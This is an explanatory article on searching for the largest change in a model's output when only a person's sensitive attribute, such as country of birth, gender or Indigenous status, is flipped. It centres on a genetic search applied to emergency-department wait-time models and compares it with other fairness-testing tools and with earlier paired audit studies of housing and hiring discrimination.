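# Searching for the largest change in a model's output when only a person's group changes

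## What does it mean to change only a person's group and compare the outputs?

Fairness testing means running decision-making software on chosen inputs to find out whether it treats people differently because of their gender, race, country of birth or another group they belong to. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use such software to score loan applications, screen candidates, estimate the risk of reoffending and predict waiting times. Some fairness tests take a single input, change only the person's group, and compare the two outputs. Worst-case testing searches for the input where this change affects the output most.

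The software is usually a trained model, a program whose internal settings have been fitted to past records, such as several years of hospital visits. We can write the model as f(x, s), where s is the sensitive attribute (also called the protected attribute), the input that records group membership, and x is everything else the model receives. The output may be a score, such as a number of minutes or a probability of default, or a yes/no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. A regression model outputs numbers on a continuous scale, and a classifier sorts people into classes.

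### One patient, entered twice

Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2022), in *Search-based fairness testing for regression-based machine learning systems*, tested models that predict how long a patient arriving at an emergency department will wait for a doctor. Hospitals across Melbourne were using software of this kind at the time. The models take 19 inputs, including the patient's age, the arrival time, the triage category (a grading of clinical urgency) and the number of people already waiting. Gender, Indigenous status and country of birth are the three sensitive inputs.

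Suppose that such a model predicts a wait of 30 minutes for a certain patient when the gender field reads "male", and 42 minutes when it reads "female" and every other field stays as it was. (The numbers are invented.) These two inputs form a flip pair: they are identical except for the value of the sensitive attribute. The flip gap is the difference between the two outputs,

|f(x, s) − f(x, s′)| = |30 − 42| = 12 minutes,

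where s and s′ are the two values of the attribute. The vertical bars discard the direction. A tester who cares which gender gets the longer prediction keeps the sign and writes +12 for "woman minus man". For a yes/no decision coded as 1 and 0, the absolute gap is either 0 or 1.

Computing the flip gap doesn't require knowing the correct waiting time. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and finding one is often the hard part of testing. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) point out in *Fairness Testing* that a flip test needs no separate oracle because it only checks whether the two outputs agree. A computer can therefore generate and grade these tests by itself. But because the test doesn't compare either output with the correct answer, a flip gap is not a measure of error. The patient in the example might actually wait 36 minutes, in which case both predictions are off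 by six minutes, or either prediction might be exactly right. The 12-minute gap shows only that the prediction for this patient depends on gender.

The search is larger when an attribute has more than two values. The country-of-birth field in the Melbourne models can take 293 values, so a single patient yields 42,778 flip pairs. A search for large gaps therefore has to cover pairs of countries as well as patients.

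### Counting the gaps, averaging them, or taking the largest

One pair says little about a model, so testers collect many and summarise them. Here are six invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted wait as a man | Predicted wait as a woman | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| B | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| C | 18 | 20 | +2 |
| D | 71 | 68 | −3 |
| E | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 41 | +1 |

One option is to count the inputs whose gap exceeds a threshold, say 10 minutes, and call each one a discriminatory instance. The table has one at that threshold, two at 5 minutes and none at 15. With a classifier, the tester needs no threshold and can count the inputs for which changing the group changes the decision. Galhotra and colleagues measure what they call causal discrimination this way, which leads to findings of the form "changing only the race alters the recommendation for 13% of possible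 applicants". For scores, though, counting ignores the size of the gap. An 11-minute gap and a 60-minute gap each add one to the total, which is the main complaint Perera and colleagues have about earlier tools.

Averaging the flip gaps takes their sizes into account, but positive and negative gaps offset each other. The signed average here is half a minute, because patient A's +12 and patient B's −9 nearly cancel. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 4.5 minutes. This better describes how much gender affects the model's predictions, but you still can't tell from it that one patient's prediction moved by 12 minutes.

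Perera and colleagues instead take the largest gap, which they call the fairness degree, D. A higher D means a less fair model. In the table, D is 12. They use the largest gap because a patient who sees a grossly overestimated wait may put off urgent treatment or leave for another clinic, and a good average across other patients does not help that patient. The drawback is that D depends on patient A alone. If a thousand patients with no gap were added, the signed average would fall to about 0.003 minutes, but D would still be 12.

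### Individual and group fairness

Flip tests belong to a broader idea, individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, state as the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. To make it exact they assume a distance d between any two people, running from 0 to 1, that expresses how alike the two are for the task at hand. They also let the classifier make its decisions partly at random, so that each person has some probability of approval. For a yes/no decision their condition then reduces to

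|p(a) − p(b)| ≤ d(a, b),

where p(a) is the probability that person a gets a yes. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chances by at most ten percentage points.

The distance d is hard to define because somebody has to decide how alike two loan applicants are. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework. A flip test avoids the problem by stipulating that the distance between two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute is zero, so any difference between their outputs breaks the condition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note the same connection in their survey *Fairness Testing*. But a flip test doesn't check any other pairs, so a lender can pass it while approving one applicant and rejecting another whose income is a dollar lower.

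Group fairness concerns averages over whole groups. Statistical parity, its simplest form, requires that the same share of each group receive the favourable outcome. Equalized odds is stricter and takes actual outcomes into account. In lending, it requires that among people who would repay, the same share of each group get a loan, and that the same hold among people who would default.

A model can satisfy either idea and fail the other. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender whose applicants are purple or green. It approves a random 30% of the purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates match, so statistical parity holds, even though the lender uses a different procedure for each race. They also consider a lender that looks only at income and savings. Changing only an applicant's age never changes this lender's decision, so every flip gap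 is zero. Yet if older people tend to earn and save more, the lender approves more of them. Income and savings are then proxies, inputs that carry information about group membership without recording it. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) criticises much of the empirical literature for estimating the effect of race on decisions, which fails to capture wider concerns about bias where the decisions are formally race-blind.

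The two ideas connect in one artificial setting, where the test inputs contain every possible x exactly once with each value of s. The difference between two groups' approval rates is then the average signed flip gap, so it cannot exceed the share of inputs whose decision changes when s is flipped. Galhotra and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a real population, the x's themselves differ between groups, so this bound is no longer guaranteed.

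Most research on search-based fairness testing has focused on individual fairness. Mamman, Imam and colleagues (2023), in *Search-Based Fairness Testing*, reviewed 20 studies and found only two that tested for group fairness.

### From matched testers to matched inputs

People used this comparison to study housing discrimination before they applied it to software. Scholars and community groups in the United States first ran paired tests of the housing market in the 1950s, according to Oh and Yinger (2015). Two testers with matching incomes and housing needs, one Black and one White, approached the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home, and each separately recorded what happened. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes the first national study, in 1977, in which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran 3,264 paired tests in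 40 metropolitan areas and found widespread discrimination against African-American homeseekers.

British researchers called the same thing a situation test. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, describe how Daniel used matched pairs of actors in the 1960s to test for racial discrimination in English housing and employment, and how Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with pairs of written job applications in 1969. Written tests are the closest precursor of the flip pair. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

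Two live testers always differ in more than their group. In a study of car dealerships that the same chapter describes, Ayres and Siegelman recruited 38 testers aged 28 to 32 with similar schooling, dressed them alike, gave them similar rental cars and had them memorise a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did. But Heckman and Siegelman, whose critique Riach and Rich discuss at length, argued that researchers could neither fully state nor defend their criteria for matching people. Testers who know the purpose of a study may also unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result.

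Chance can also make the two testers' results differ. Another customer may take the flat between the two visits, or the agent may be in a hurry during one of them. To see how much this matters, researchers in the 2000 US housing study sent a third tester in two metropolitan areas, so that two testers of the same race visited the same agent. Turner and James report that most, and perhaps all, of the cases in which the minority tester was treated better appeared to be due to chance. Many housing researchers therefore prefer a "net" figure, the share of tests favouring the White tester minus the share favouring the minority tester. It works like the signed average in the table above and has the same weakness, because real discrimination in opposite directions cancels along with the noise.

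Testing software avoids most of these difficulties. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, observe that an investigator with access to an algorithm can find out how its decision would have changed if one feature of an applicant had been different. Nobody can meaningfully ask a human recruiter that question. The two inputs are identical in every other field. A model with no built-in randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so a 12-minute gap cannot be due to who called first. The tester can try thousands of pairs without training anyone, and can use made-up people. This all depends on access, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the law should require firms to store their models and training data and open them to examination.

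Some computerised versions of situation testing use recorded decisions instead of invented pairs. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a data-mining version that takes a person with a complaint, finds similar people from both groups in the records, and compares how the two sets fared. They also object to the "idealized comparison" behind the older method, because gender may itself have shaped the salary that the comparison holds fixed. There is a separate dispute over whether changing only a person's group gives a meaningful comparison at all.

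### What the tester can see, and which inputs are allowed

A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box testing also uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Mamman and colleagues list several tools that use the gradients of neural networks to find discriminatory instances. Perera and colleagues had the Melbourne model files but not the patient records or source code behind them, and their method needs only predictions.

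The tester must also choose the test domain, the set of inputs that the search may try. Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, starts from a schema listing the fields and their permitted values. It can combine those values freely, so the domain may include unrealistic people, such as a five-year-old who lives in a nursing home. A bank could instead restrict the test to applicants who resemble its own customers, but Galhotra and colleagues warn that this could hide discrimination that the wider domain would expose. Adding inputs to a domain can raise D, the largest gap, but can never lower it, so a reported D means little unless the domain is reported too.

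Testing every possible input is infeasible for all but toy systems, since ten fields with ten values each already allow ten billion combinations. A random sample is enough to estimate a count or an average. Themis draws random inputs until the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), is small enough, where p is the share of inputs so far whose output changed, r is the number of inputs drawn, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Estimating a share of about 13% to within one percentage point takes some 4,350 inputs, however large the domain. But if only one input in a million produces the largest gap, D, that many random draws will miss it more than 99 times in 100. A tester who wants to find D therefore needs a method that steers towards it, such as the genetic search that Perera and colleagues devised.

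## How does a genetic search look for the largest gap, and what did it find?

Finding D, the largest flip gap, is an optimisation problem. Perera and colleagues state it as

D = max |f(x, s) − f(x, s′)|,

where the maximum runs over every x in the test domain and every pair of different values s and s′. When they test for country of birth, x holds the other 18 fields, including gender and Indigenous status, and both members of the flip pair share them. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, later took a signed maximum for each group separately, which keeps the direction.

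For one fixed patient, the largest gap is the highest prediction minus the lowest, so finding it takes 293 predictions, one for each country of birth, rather than a separate check of all 42,778 pairs. Finding the patient with the largest gap is harder. Following gradients doesn't help, because the wait-time models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes/no questions, so the forest's output moves in steps. A slight change to an input usually has no effect on the output, which leaves no gradient to follow.

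### Why random sampling misses a small region

Suppose that the inputs with the largest gaps make up a share p of the test domain. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the hospital experiment, random testing tried an average of 14,341 inputs in two hours when the attribute was country of birth. With that many draws, the chances are as follows.

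| Share of the domain with the largest gaps | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.4% |

It takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that contains a fraction p of the inputs. If the region contains one in 100,000 inputs, that means 300,000 draws, or about 42 hours at the same speed.

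Regions this small arise easily because the probabilities of separate conditions multiply. A model might behave oddly only for patients in one particular triage category out of five who arrive between 2 and 4 a.m., are in their nineties, and came by one particular mode of transport out of ten. If the tester draws ages evenly from 0 to 99 and every other field evenly too, one input in 6,000 meets all four conditions, and 14,341 draws will very probably include at least one. If the odd behaviour also affects only people born in one particular country, a random pair of countries includes that country with probability 2/293. Only about one draw in 879,000 then reveals the gap, and the chance of seeing it in two hours drops to 1.6%.

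### The algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and makes new candidates by combining and altering the better ones. In Perera and colleagues' version, each candidate is a test input.

1. Draw 100 random inputs as the first population.
2. Give each input a fitness, which is its flip gap for one pair of attribute values. Half the time, use the cached pair, meaning the two values that produced the largest gap so far. Otherwise draw two values at random. If the resulting gap sets a new record, put its pair in the cache.
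3. Pick parents by roulette selection, in which an input's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. An input with a gap of 20 minutes is twice as likely to become a parent as one with a gap of 10.
4. With probability 0.75, cross the two parents. Each field except the sensitive one has an even chance of swapping, so each of the two children gets a mixture.
5. Mutate both children. In the first child, each field has a 70% chance of receiving a new random value from its whole permitted range. In the second, each field has the same chance of receiving a new value, but only from the range between the two parents' values.
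6. Add some new random inputs, at a rate of 10%. In early trials the search tended to get stuck at a local optimum, an input that beats its neighbours but not the best input elsewhere, and the newcomers give it other places to look.
7. Pool the old population with the new inputs and keep the 100 with the highest fitness.
8. Take the best input and try changing each field by plus or minus one, keeping any change that widens the gap. Then go back to step 3, until time runs out.

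The researchers chose the numbers with irace, a program that tunes an algorithm's settings automatically. Their published tool, SBFT, has the same defaults except for a mutation probability of 0.8, and it caps a run at 1,000 generations. The user defines the test domain by supplying the permitted range of each field.

The cache matters most when the attribute has many values. Suppose the model's predictions for one country differ from those for all the others. A random pair includes that country 0.7% of the time, but once the country is in the cache, just over half of all comparisons include it. With the four gender values, a random pair already includes any given value half the time, and the cache raises this only to 75%.

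The mutation rate is so high that the first child is closer to a random input than to a mix of its parents. Each of its 18 fields has a 70% chance of being redrawn at random, so on average it keeps only about five from its parents. The second child's values stay between those of its parents, so mutation can't change a field where both parents have the same value. That child and the local search make the fine adjustments. The experiments compare the whole algorithm with competing methods, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

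### One generation by hand

An invented model predicts a person's wait from two ordinary fields, the arrival hour h (0 to 23) and the number of people waiting q (0 to 20), and from their country of birth, which can be A, B, C or D. The predicted wait is 10 + 2q minutes for everyone, plus hq/10 minutes for people born in C. The flip gap is therefore hq/10 minutes if the pair of countries includes C and zero otherwise. The formula gives a largest gap of 23 × 20/10 = 46 minutes, but the search has to find it by trying inputs.

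Start with a population of four instead of 100. The first input has no cached pair to use, so it gets a random one.

| Input | Hour | People waiting | Countries compared | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3 | A and C (random, then cached) | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | A and C (from the cache) | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | B and D (random) | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | A and C (from the cache) | 3.0 |

Input 3 has a fitness of zero because the pair compared happened to leave out C. If the comparison had included C, the gap would have been 9 minutes, the largest of the four. Fitness is therefore a quick estimate that can be well below an input's largest gap.

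The fitnesses sum to 16.8, so the roulette picks input 1 with probability 39%, input 2 with 43%, input 4 with 18%, and input 3 never. Suppose it picks inputs 1 and 2. Input 1 has a late hour and a short queue, and input 2 has an early hour and a long queue. Crossover swaps the queues, which gives children (22, 18) and (4, 3). The first child has a gap of 39.6 minutes, but the search mutates children before scoring them. Mutation happens to keep this child's hour and replace its queue with 14, so it becomes (22, 14). In the second child, the hour may take any value from 4 to 22 and the queue any value from 3 to 18. Suppose it becomes (17, 12). One new random input, (9, 5), joins them.

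With the cached pair, the children score 30.8 and 20.4. The newcomer draws A and D and scores zero. The two children and their parents are the best four of the seven inputs now in the pool, so inputs 3 and 4 and the newcomer drop out.

The local search then starts from (22, 14). Moving the hour to 21 narrows the gap and moving it to 23 widens it to 32.2, so the search keeps 23. Adding one person to the queue widens the gap again, to 34.5. The best gap rises from 7.2 to 34.5 minutes in one generation. Even if crossover and mutation contributed nothing more, five further rounds of local search would bring the queue to 20 and the gap to 46.

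This example suits the method because the gap grows smoothly as either field increases, so an input that is partly right scores better than one that is entirely wrong. If the gap were 46 minutes at (23, 20) and zero everywhere else, every other input would score the same, so selection could not favour any of them and the search would do no better than random draws. A forest of many trees probably falls between these two cases, since an input that meets some of the conditions may trigger the unusual behaviour in some of the trees.

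### Why the result is a lower bound

If we had stopped the example after one generation, we would have reported 34.5 minutes when the true D was 46. D is always at least as large as the gap the search finds, and anyone with the model can check that gap by rerunning the flip pair that produced it. But the search can miss a larger gap. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and that the true D may be higher than the value it finds.

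So a high result is much stronger evidence against a model than a low result is in its favour. Repeating the search helps, but the runs can give similar results and still all miss the largest gap, because they may all stop at the same local optimum. The best lower bound from repeated runs is the largest gap any of them found, which is at least as high as the medians the paper tabulates.

Because the search compares only two countries at a time, it may never have tried the most extreme pair for the patient with the largest gap it found. Running that patient through all 293 countries would take 293 predictions, about 1% of those used in a two-hour run, and could increase the measured gap but not reduce it.

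### The hospital experiment

The 12 models come from *Emergency medicine patient wait time multivariable prediction models* (2021). Walker, Jiarpakdee and colleagues built one for each of ten emergency departments in Melbourne and two in Queensland. They trained the models on 1,388,509 visits from 2017 and 2018 and checked them against 542,100 visits from 2019. Across the departments, the median wait ranged from 24 to 54 minutes, and the forests' median error ranged from 22.6 to 44.0 minutes. The three inputs that contributed most to the forests' predictions were triage category, arrival hour and the average wait of the last few patients. Walker and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether the predictions were biased, because no reliable test existed for healthcare data. They cited a personal communication from Aldeida Aleti, who later developed the genetic search with Perera and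 others.

Perera and colleagues tested each model separately for country of birth, Indigenous status (six possible values) and gender (four). They compared the genetic search with four other methods: plain random testing; Themis, which also draws inputs at random; Aequitas, which searches near inputs whose gap exceeds a threshold; and symbolic generation, which approximates the model's decision rules and builds inputs from them. Each method ran 20 times for every combination of hospital and attribute, with two hours per run. Across all methods, this came to 3,600 runs and 7,200 hours of testing.

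These are the median results, in minutes, for ten of the 36 combinations. The hospitals appear under code numbers.

| Attribute and hospital | Genetic search | Random testing | Aequitas | Themis | Symbolic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth, H5 | 44.81 | 27.86 | 20.64 | 23.16 | 2.28 |
| Country of birth, H7 | 43.87 | 37.58 | 34.36 | 34.53 | 3.27 |
| Country of birth, H2 | 27.53 | 19.49 | 15.74 | 14.87 | 5.88 |
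| Country of birth, H10 | 8.73 | 8.73 | 8.71 | 8.71 | 8.55 |
| Indigenous status, H7 | 48.85 | 45.45 | 46.85 | 37.75 | under 0.01 |
| Indigenous status, H3 | 29.09 | 25.84 | 27.92 | 27.10 | 2.30 |
| Indigenous status, H9 | 16.92 | 16.92 | 16.92 | 16.92 | under 0.01 |
| Gender, H1 | 20.41 | 3.53 | 20.08 | 19.99 | 0.02 |
| Gender, H7 | 2.89 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 0.23 |
| Gender, H6 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 0.01 |

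The largest gap is 48.85 minutes, at H7, between the predictions for two patients who differ only in the Indigenous status field. A typical patient in these departments waits less than an hour. The genetic search's median result was above 10 minutes in only ten of the 36 combinations and below 3 minutes in 20. For gender, the median was below 3 minutes at nine of the 12 hospitals.

The gap at a single hospital can vary widely by attribute. H7 has gaps of over 40 minutes for country of birth and Indigenous status, but less than 3 for gender. H1 shows the reverse pattern, with gaps of about 20 minutes for gender, 2.5 for country of birth, and almost zero for Indigenous status. All 12 models use the same learning method and list of fields, so most of the differences between hospitals presumably come from the patient records at each site.

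The large gender gap at H1 was also hard to find. At least half of the random-testing runs ended at 3.53 minutes or less, although the model contains a gap of more than 20 minutes. A tester using only random testing could easily have repeated the run several times, seen similarly small gaps, and concluded that gender hardly mattered there. The genetic search had trouble too. Perera and colleagues measure speed by the area under the curve of the best gap over time, scaled from 0 to 1, so a method that finds a large gap immediately scores close to 1. The genetic search's median score was only 0.15 for gender at H1, compared with 0.91 for country of birth at H5. Many of its runs at H1 probably found the large gap late, and might have missed it with a shorter time limit.

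### How much better is the search than random testing?

The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 111% over the best existing approaches. That figure compares the genetic search with Aequitas on country of birth at H5, where the genetic search averaged 44.94 minutes. Random testing did better than Aequitas there, and the genetic search's margin over random testing was 52%. The abstract's figure for speed, 190%, also compares the genetic search with Aequitas at H5, and the corresponding figure against random testing was 67%.

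A lead of 52% over the simplest possible method is still substantial, and the advantage is consistent for country of birth. For country of birth, the genetic search's median beat random testing's by at least 15% at 11 of the 12 hospitals, and by five minutes or more at four. For Indigenous status, the lead reached 15% at only one hospital. For gender, it reached 15% at five hospitals, but was less than a minute at all of these except H1. The two methods' gender results were identical to two decimal places at five hospitals.

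The cache would produce this pattern, because it helps most when there are many values to choose from. The ties probably occur because a decision tree gives the same prediction to every input that follows the same path through it, so a forest's largest gap may extend over a whole block of inputs. If the block is big, 14,000 random draws will land in it many times, and a more sophisticated method can't find a larger gap.

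Aequitas and Themis did poorly on country of birth in large part because they use many predictions on each patient. Aequitas tries every country, and Themis continues until it finds a gap above the threshold. In two hours, each tested about 100 patients, while the genetic search tested 14,455. The total number of predictions was about the same, since the genetic search needs two per input, or 28,910 in total, and testing 100 patients with all 293 countries takes 29,300. Like the genetic search, random testing checks only one pair of countries per patient, and covering more patients this way gave better results at most hospitals. Symbolic generation tested an average of only eight inputs in two hours because it makes thousands of extra predictions to approximate the model around each one.

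The threshold also limited Aequitas, which begins its local search only after it has found a gap larger than the threshold. Perera and colleagues set it at 10 minutes, and Aequitas's median result exceeded that in only seven of the 36 combinations. In the other 29, a typical run never got past the opening random phase, so the comparison provides little evidence about its local search. The researchers also tuned the genetic search's settings automatically but ran the competing methods with fixed thresholds or published settings. Random testing is the fairest comparison in the experiment because it has no settings to tune.

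Some of the genetic search's wins in the paper are too small to matter. Perera and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney test to check whether one method's results tend to be higher than another's. They also use Â₁₂, which estimates the probability that a run of the first method beats a run of the second. A value of 0.5 means the methods are even, and the researchers call anything from 0.75 upwards a large effect. Both measures depend on which result is higher, not by how much. At H10, for country of birth, the genetic search's median was 8.73 minutes and Aequitas's was 8.71, a difference of about one second of waiting time, yet Â₁₂ is 0.99 and the result is highly significant. For gender, the paper reports large effects over the other methods at ten hospitals, but at four of them the medians of the genetic search and random testing are the same to two decimals.

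The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the genetic search finds larger gaps when an attribute has hundreds of values. For an attribute with four or six values, random testing usually found gaps nearly as large, and it is far simpler to run. However, random testing could still miss a large gap, as it did at H1.

### Outlying waits and odd inputs

These numbers don't measure how many patients a large gap affects. Perera and colleagues didn't have the patient records, so they couldn't count how many real patients resemble the hypothetical one with the 48.85-minute gap, or check whether there had ever been any. The paper plots the distribution of gaps of at least one minute among the inputs each method tried. But the genetic search is designed to collect inputs with large gaps, so we can't use its distribution to estimate how common such gaps are among real patients.

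Perera and colleagues also acknowledge that outliers in the data may bias a maximum. They respond that Walker and colleagues had removed outlying waits before training the models, using a limit of 360 minutes and a standard statistical cut-off for unusually high values. This removed 13,612 visits, about 0.7%, most of which were data-entry errors.

This answer deals with part of the problem. Each tree in a forest sorts the training patients by their characteristics into groups called leaves, then predicts the average wait in the leaf where an input lands. If a clerk's mistake had left a wait of 3,000 minutes in a small leaf, any test input that landed there would have received an absurd prediction. Removing such records prevents that, but the rule is based only on the length of the wait. A patient with an unusual combination of age, triage category, arrival hour and country of birth stays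 in the data as long as the wait was unremarkable.

Small leaves can produce large gaps even when the records are correct. The models represent each country as its own yes/no field, so a tree can split on whether a patient was born in a particular country. Suppose three people from that country arrived on bad nights and waited around 190 minutes, while similar patients from elsewhere waited around 40. If 30 trees out of 100 put those three in a leaf of their own, changing the country on a matching input moves the forest's prediction by 0.3 × 150 = 45 minutes. All the waits in this made-up example are well under the six-hour limit.

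The search can also try inputs unlike any in the data. It draws each field from its own permitted range, and crossover then mixes the fields of different inputs, so it can try a department with nobody in any queue and a recent average wait of five hours, and the model will still output a number. Researchers who study feature importance, or which inputs a model relies on most, have the same problem, because a common technique shuffles one column of the data to see how much worse the predictions get. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling can create impossible people, such as retired children or people who finished high school before they were born.

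*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how a random forest behaves in regions with no training data. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on the first of two inputs, but the inputs were strongly correlated, so the training points lay along a diagonal and left two corners empty. Where there was data, the forest's predictions were close to correct and depended little on the second input. In the empty corners, the predictions also changed with the second input, because the trees had no nearby cases to average. Each tree instead used cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, and the forest averaged the results. Similarly, when the genetic search reaches an empty region of a wait-time model, the country field may determine which distant group of patients a tree uses. The resulting gap can be large even if the records contain no pattern of longer waits for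 people from that country.

More data reduces this effect but may not remove it. When Hooker and Mentch increased the sample, the distortion disappeared for weakly correlated inputs. For strongly correlated inputs, it shrank but remained at 5,000 observations, the largest sample they tried. The hospital models each had far more training data, between 45,000 and 215,000 visits, but those visits have to cover 293 countries and every combination of the other fields.

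The largest gap also depends on the type of model. Walker and colleagues fitted linear regressions too, and their accuracy differed negligibly from that of the forests at all 12 hospitals. A plain linear regression adds up a separate contribution from each field, so a given change of country shifts every patient's prediction by the same amount, and no part of the test domain has an unusually large gap. The forests' extreme pairs exist because a forest can treat the same country differently at different hours and in different queues. One would need to check the training records to tell whether the 45-minute pair at H5 reflects something that happened to patients there or only how the trees predict in a region with no training data.

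## How do other fairness-testing searches differ?

Most fairness-testing tools try to collect as many discriminatory instances as they can, rather than find the largest flip gap. For example, *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) introduced EIDIG, a tool whose main phase aims to generate "as many individual discriminatory instances as possible".

One reason to search for many discriminatory inputs is to repair the model. A developer can relabel them, add them to the training data and retrain the model, whereas adding a single extreme pair would make almost no difference. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) tried this on six models in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*. They added an average of 7,463 generated inputs to each training set, and the estimated share of discriminatory inputs fell by an average of 43%.

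The other reason is that most of these tools test classifiers, whose decision either changes or doesn't. One change can't be larger than another unless the tester looks at the probability behind the decision.

### From random sampling to local search

Themis, the black-box random sampler from 2017, has a shortcut for testing combinations of attributes. A tester may want to know whether software discriminates by race, by age, or by both, and the number of such sets doubles with every attribute added. But if changing race alone alters the decision for 13% of inputs, then allowing race and age to change must alter it for at least 13%, because race-only changes are still allowed. Themis can therefore skip any set that contains a smaller set already found to exceed the discrimination limit. Galhotra and colleagues report that shortcuts of this kind cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 to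 1,000. They tested 20 pieces of software, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination, and found that methods for removing discrimination sometimes left software that discriminated on as much as 98% of the inputs in part of the domain.

Random sampling is a slow way to collect examples. If 3% of inputs are discriminatory, the tester must try about 33 to find one. Udeshi and colleagues built Aequitas to find them faster, using a two-phase search that also works with black-box access.

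1. The global phase draws random inputs, tries every value of the sensitive attribute on each, and keeps the inputs whose flip gap exceeds the threshold.
2. The local phase starts from each input it kept, picks one non-sensitive field, adds or subtracts one, and tests again. It then continues from the changed input.
3. In the most elaborate of three versions, the tool adjusts its odds after every local test. A hit makes it slightly more likely to pick the same field and the same direction again, and a miss makes it less likely to repeat the direction.
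4. The run ends after a set time or a set number of instances.

The local phase of Aequitas relies on most models responding only slightly to a small change in the input, so the neighbours of a discriminatory input are probably discriminatory too. The researchers tested Aequitas on six classifiers trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For one classifier designed to be fair, 70.3% of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory, compared with 3.45% for random testing.

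That 70% measures how well the tool finds discriminatory inputs and is a poor guide to how common they are. Udeshi and colleagues estimated from random samples that only 3.86% of the test domain was discriminatory for the same classifier.

### Why a threshold gives the search no reason to climb

With a threshold of 10 minutes, a local search counts a gap of 11 minutes and a gap of 45 minutes each as one discriminatory instance, so once it has reached the smaller gap, nothing steers it towards the larger one.

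In the invented wait-time model, the flip gap is hq/10 minutes, where h is the arrival hour (0 to 23) and q is the number of people waiting (0 to 20). At h = 15 and q = 15, the gap is 22.5 minutes. Adding one to either field widens it to 24 minutes, and subtracting one narrows it to 21. A search for the largest gap adds one each time and reaches the maximum of 46 minutes in 13 steps. Aequitas counts all four moves as hits, so adjusting its odds only makes it more likely to repeat its last move, even if that move narrowed the gap.

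The threshold steers the search only when the gap is close to 10 minutes. At h = 11 and q = 10 the gap is 11 minutes, and subtracting one from either field lowers it to 10 or 9.9, neither of which is above the threshold. The search therefore moves towards later hours and longer queues. A few steps further, all the neighbouring inputs have gaps above 10 minutes, so the threshold no longer steers the search. Of the 504 inputs in this small domain, 222 have a gap above 10 minutes but only six have a gap above 40.

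A tester can report the largest gap among the collected instances, which is a valid lower bound on D. A higher threshold would exclude the small gaps, but the local phase might then never begin, as often happened in the hospital experiment. Starting with a low threshold and raising it to the largest gap found so far would work better. Only moves that widen the gap would then count as hits, so the same local search would move toward larger gaps.

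### Using explanations and gradients to steer

Steps of plus or minus one take a long time to cross a wide region with no discriminatory inputs. Symbolic generation, which Aggarwal, Lohia and colleagues published in 2019, can jump across it. According to *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022), symbolic generation sorts the available records into clusters, takes starting points from each in turn, and fits a decision tree that approximates the model. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "over 40, and works fewer than 35 hours a week". The tool can reverse one condition and use a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, to produce an input that meets the new list.

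This method needs only black-box access, but building the explanations and solving the constraints takes time. In *MAFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own tool on neural networks. Their tool produced almost four times as many discriminatory instances and was about 33 times as fast.

A tool with white-box access can use the model's gradients to decide how to change an input. ADF (2020) and EIDIG both do this for neural networks. EIDIG's global phase takes a person from the data and tries every value of the sensitive attribute. If the decision changes, it has found a discriminatory instance. If not, it picks the version whose output differs most from the original's and computes the gradients for both. It then changes the fields where the two gradients have the same sign, in the direction that makes the model less confident in its current decision about both versions,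 and tries again. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it does this up to ten times.

Suppose a bank's model approves loans when the probability of repayment is above 0.5, and gives an applicant 0.70 as a man and 0.62 as a woman. Both get the loan, so this is not a discriminatory instance. EIDIG might lower the applicant's income and savings until the figures are 0.55 and 0.47. Now only the man gets the loan, so the search has succeeded, although the gap is still 0.08. Another applicant might score 0.95 as a man and 0.60 as a woman. That gap is more than four times as large, but EIDIG doesn't count it because both versions get the loan. The search therefore moves toward the decision boundary, where even a tiny gap can change the outcome, but the largest gaps may be elsewhere.

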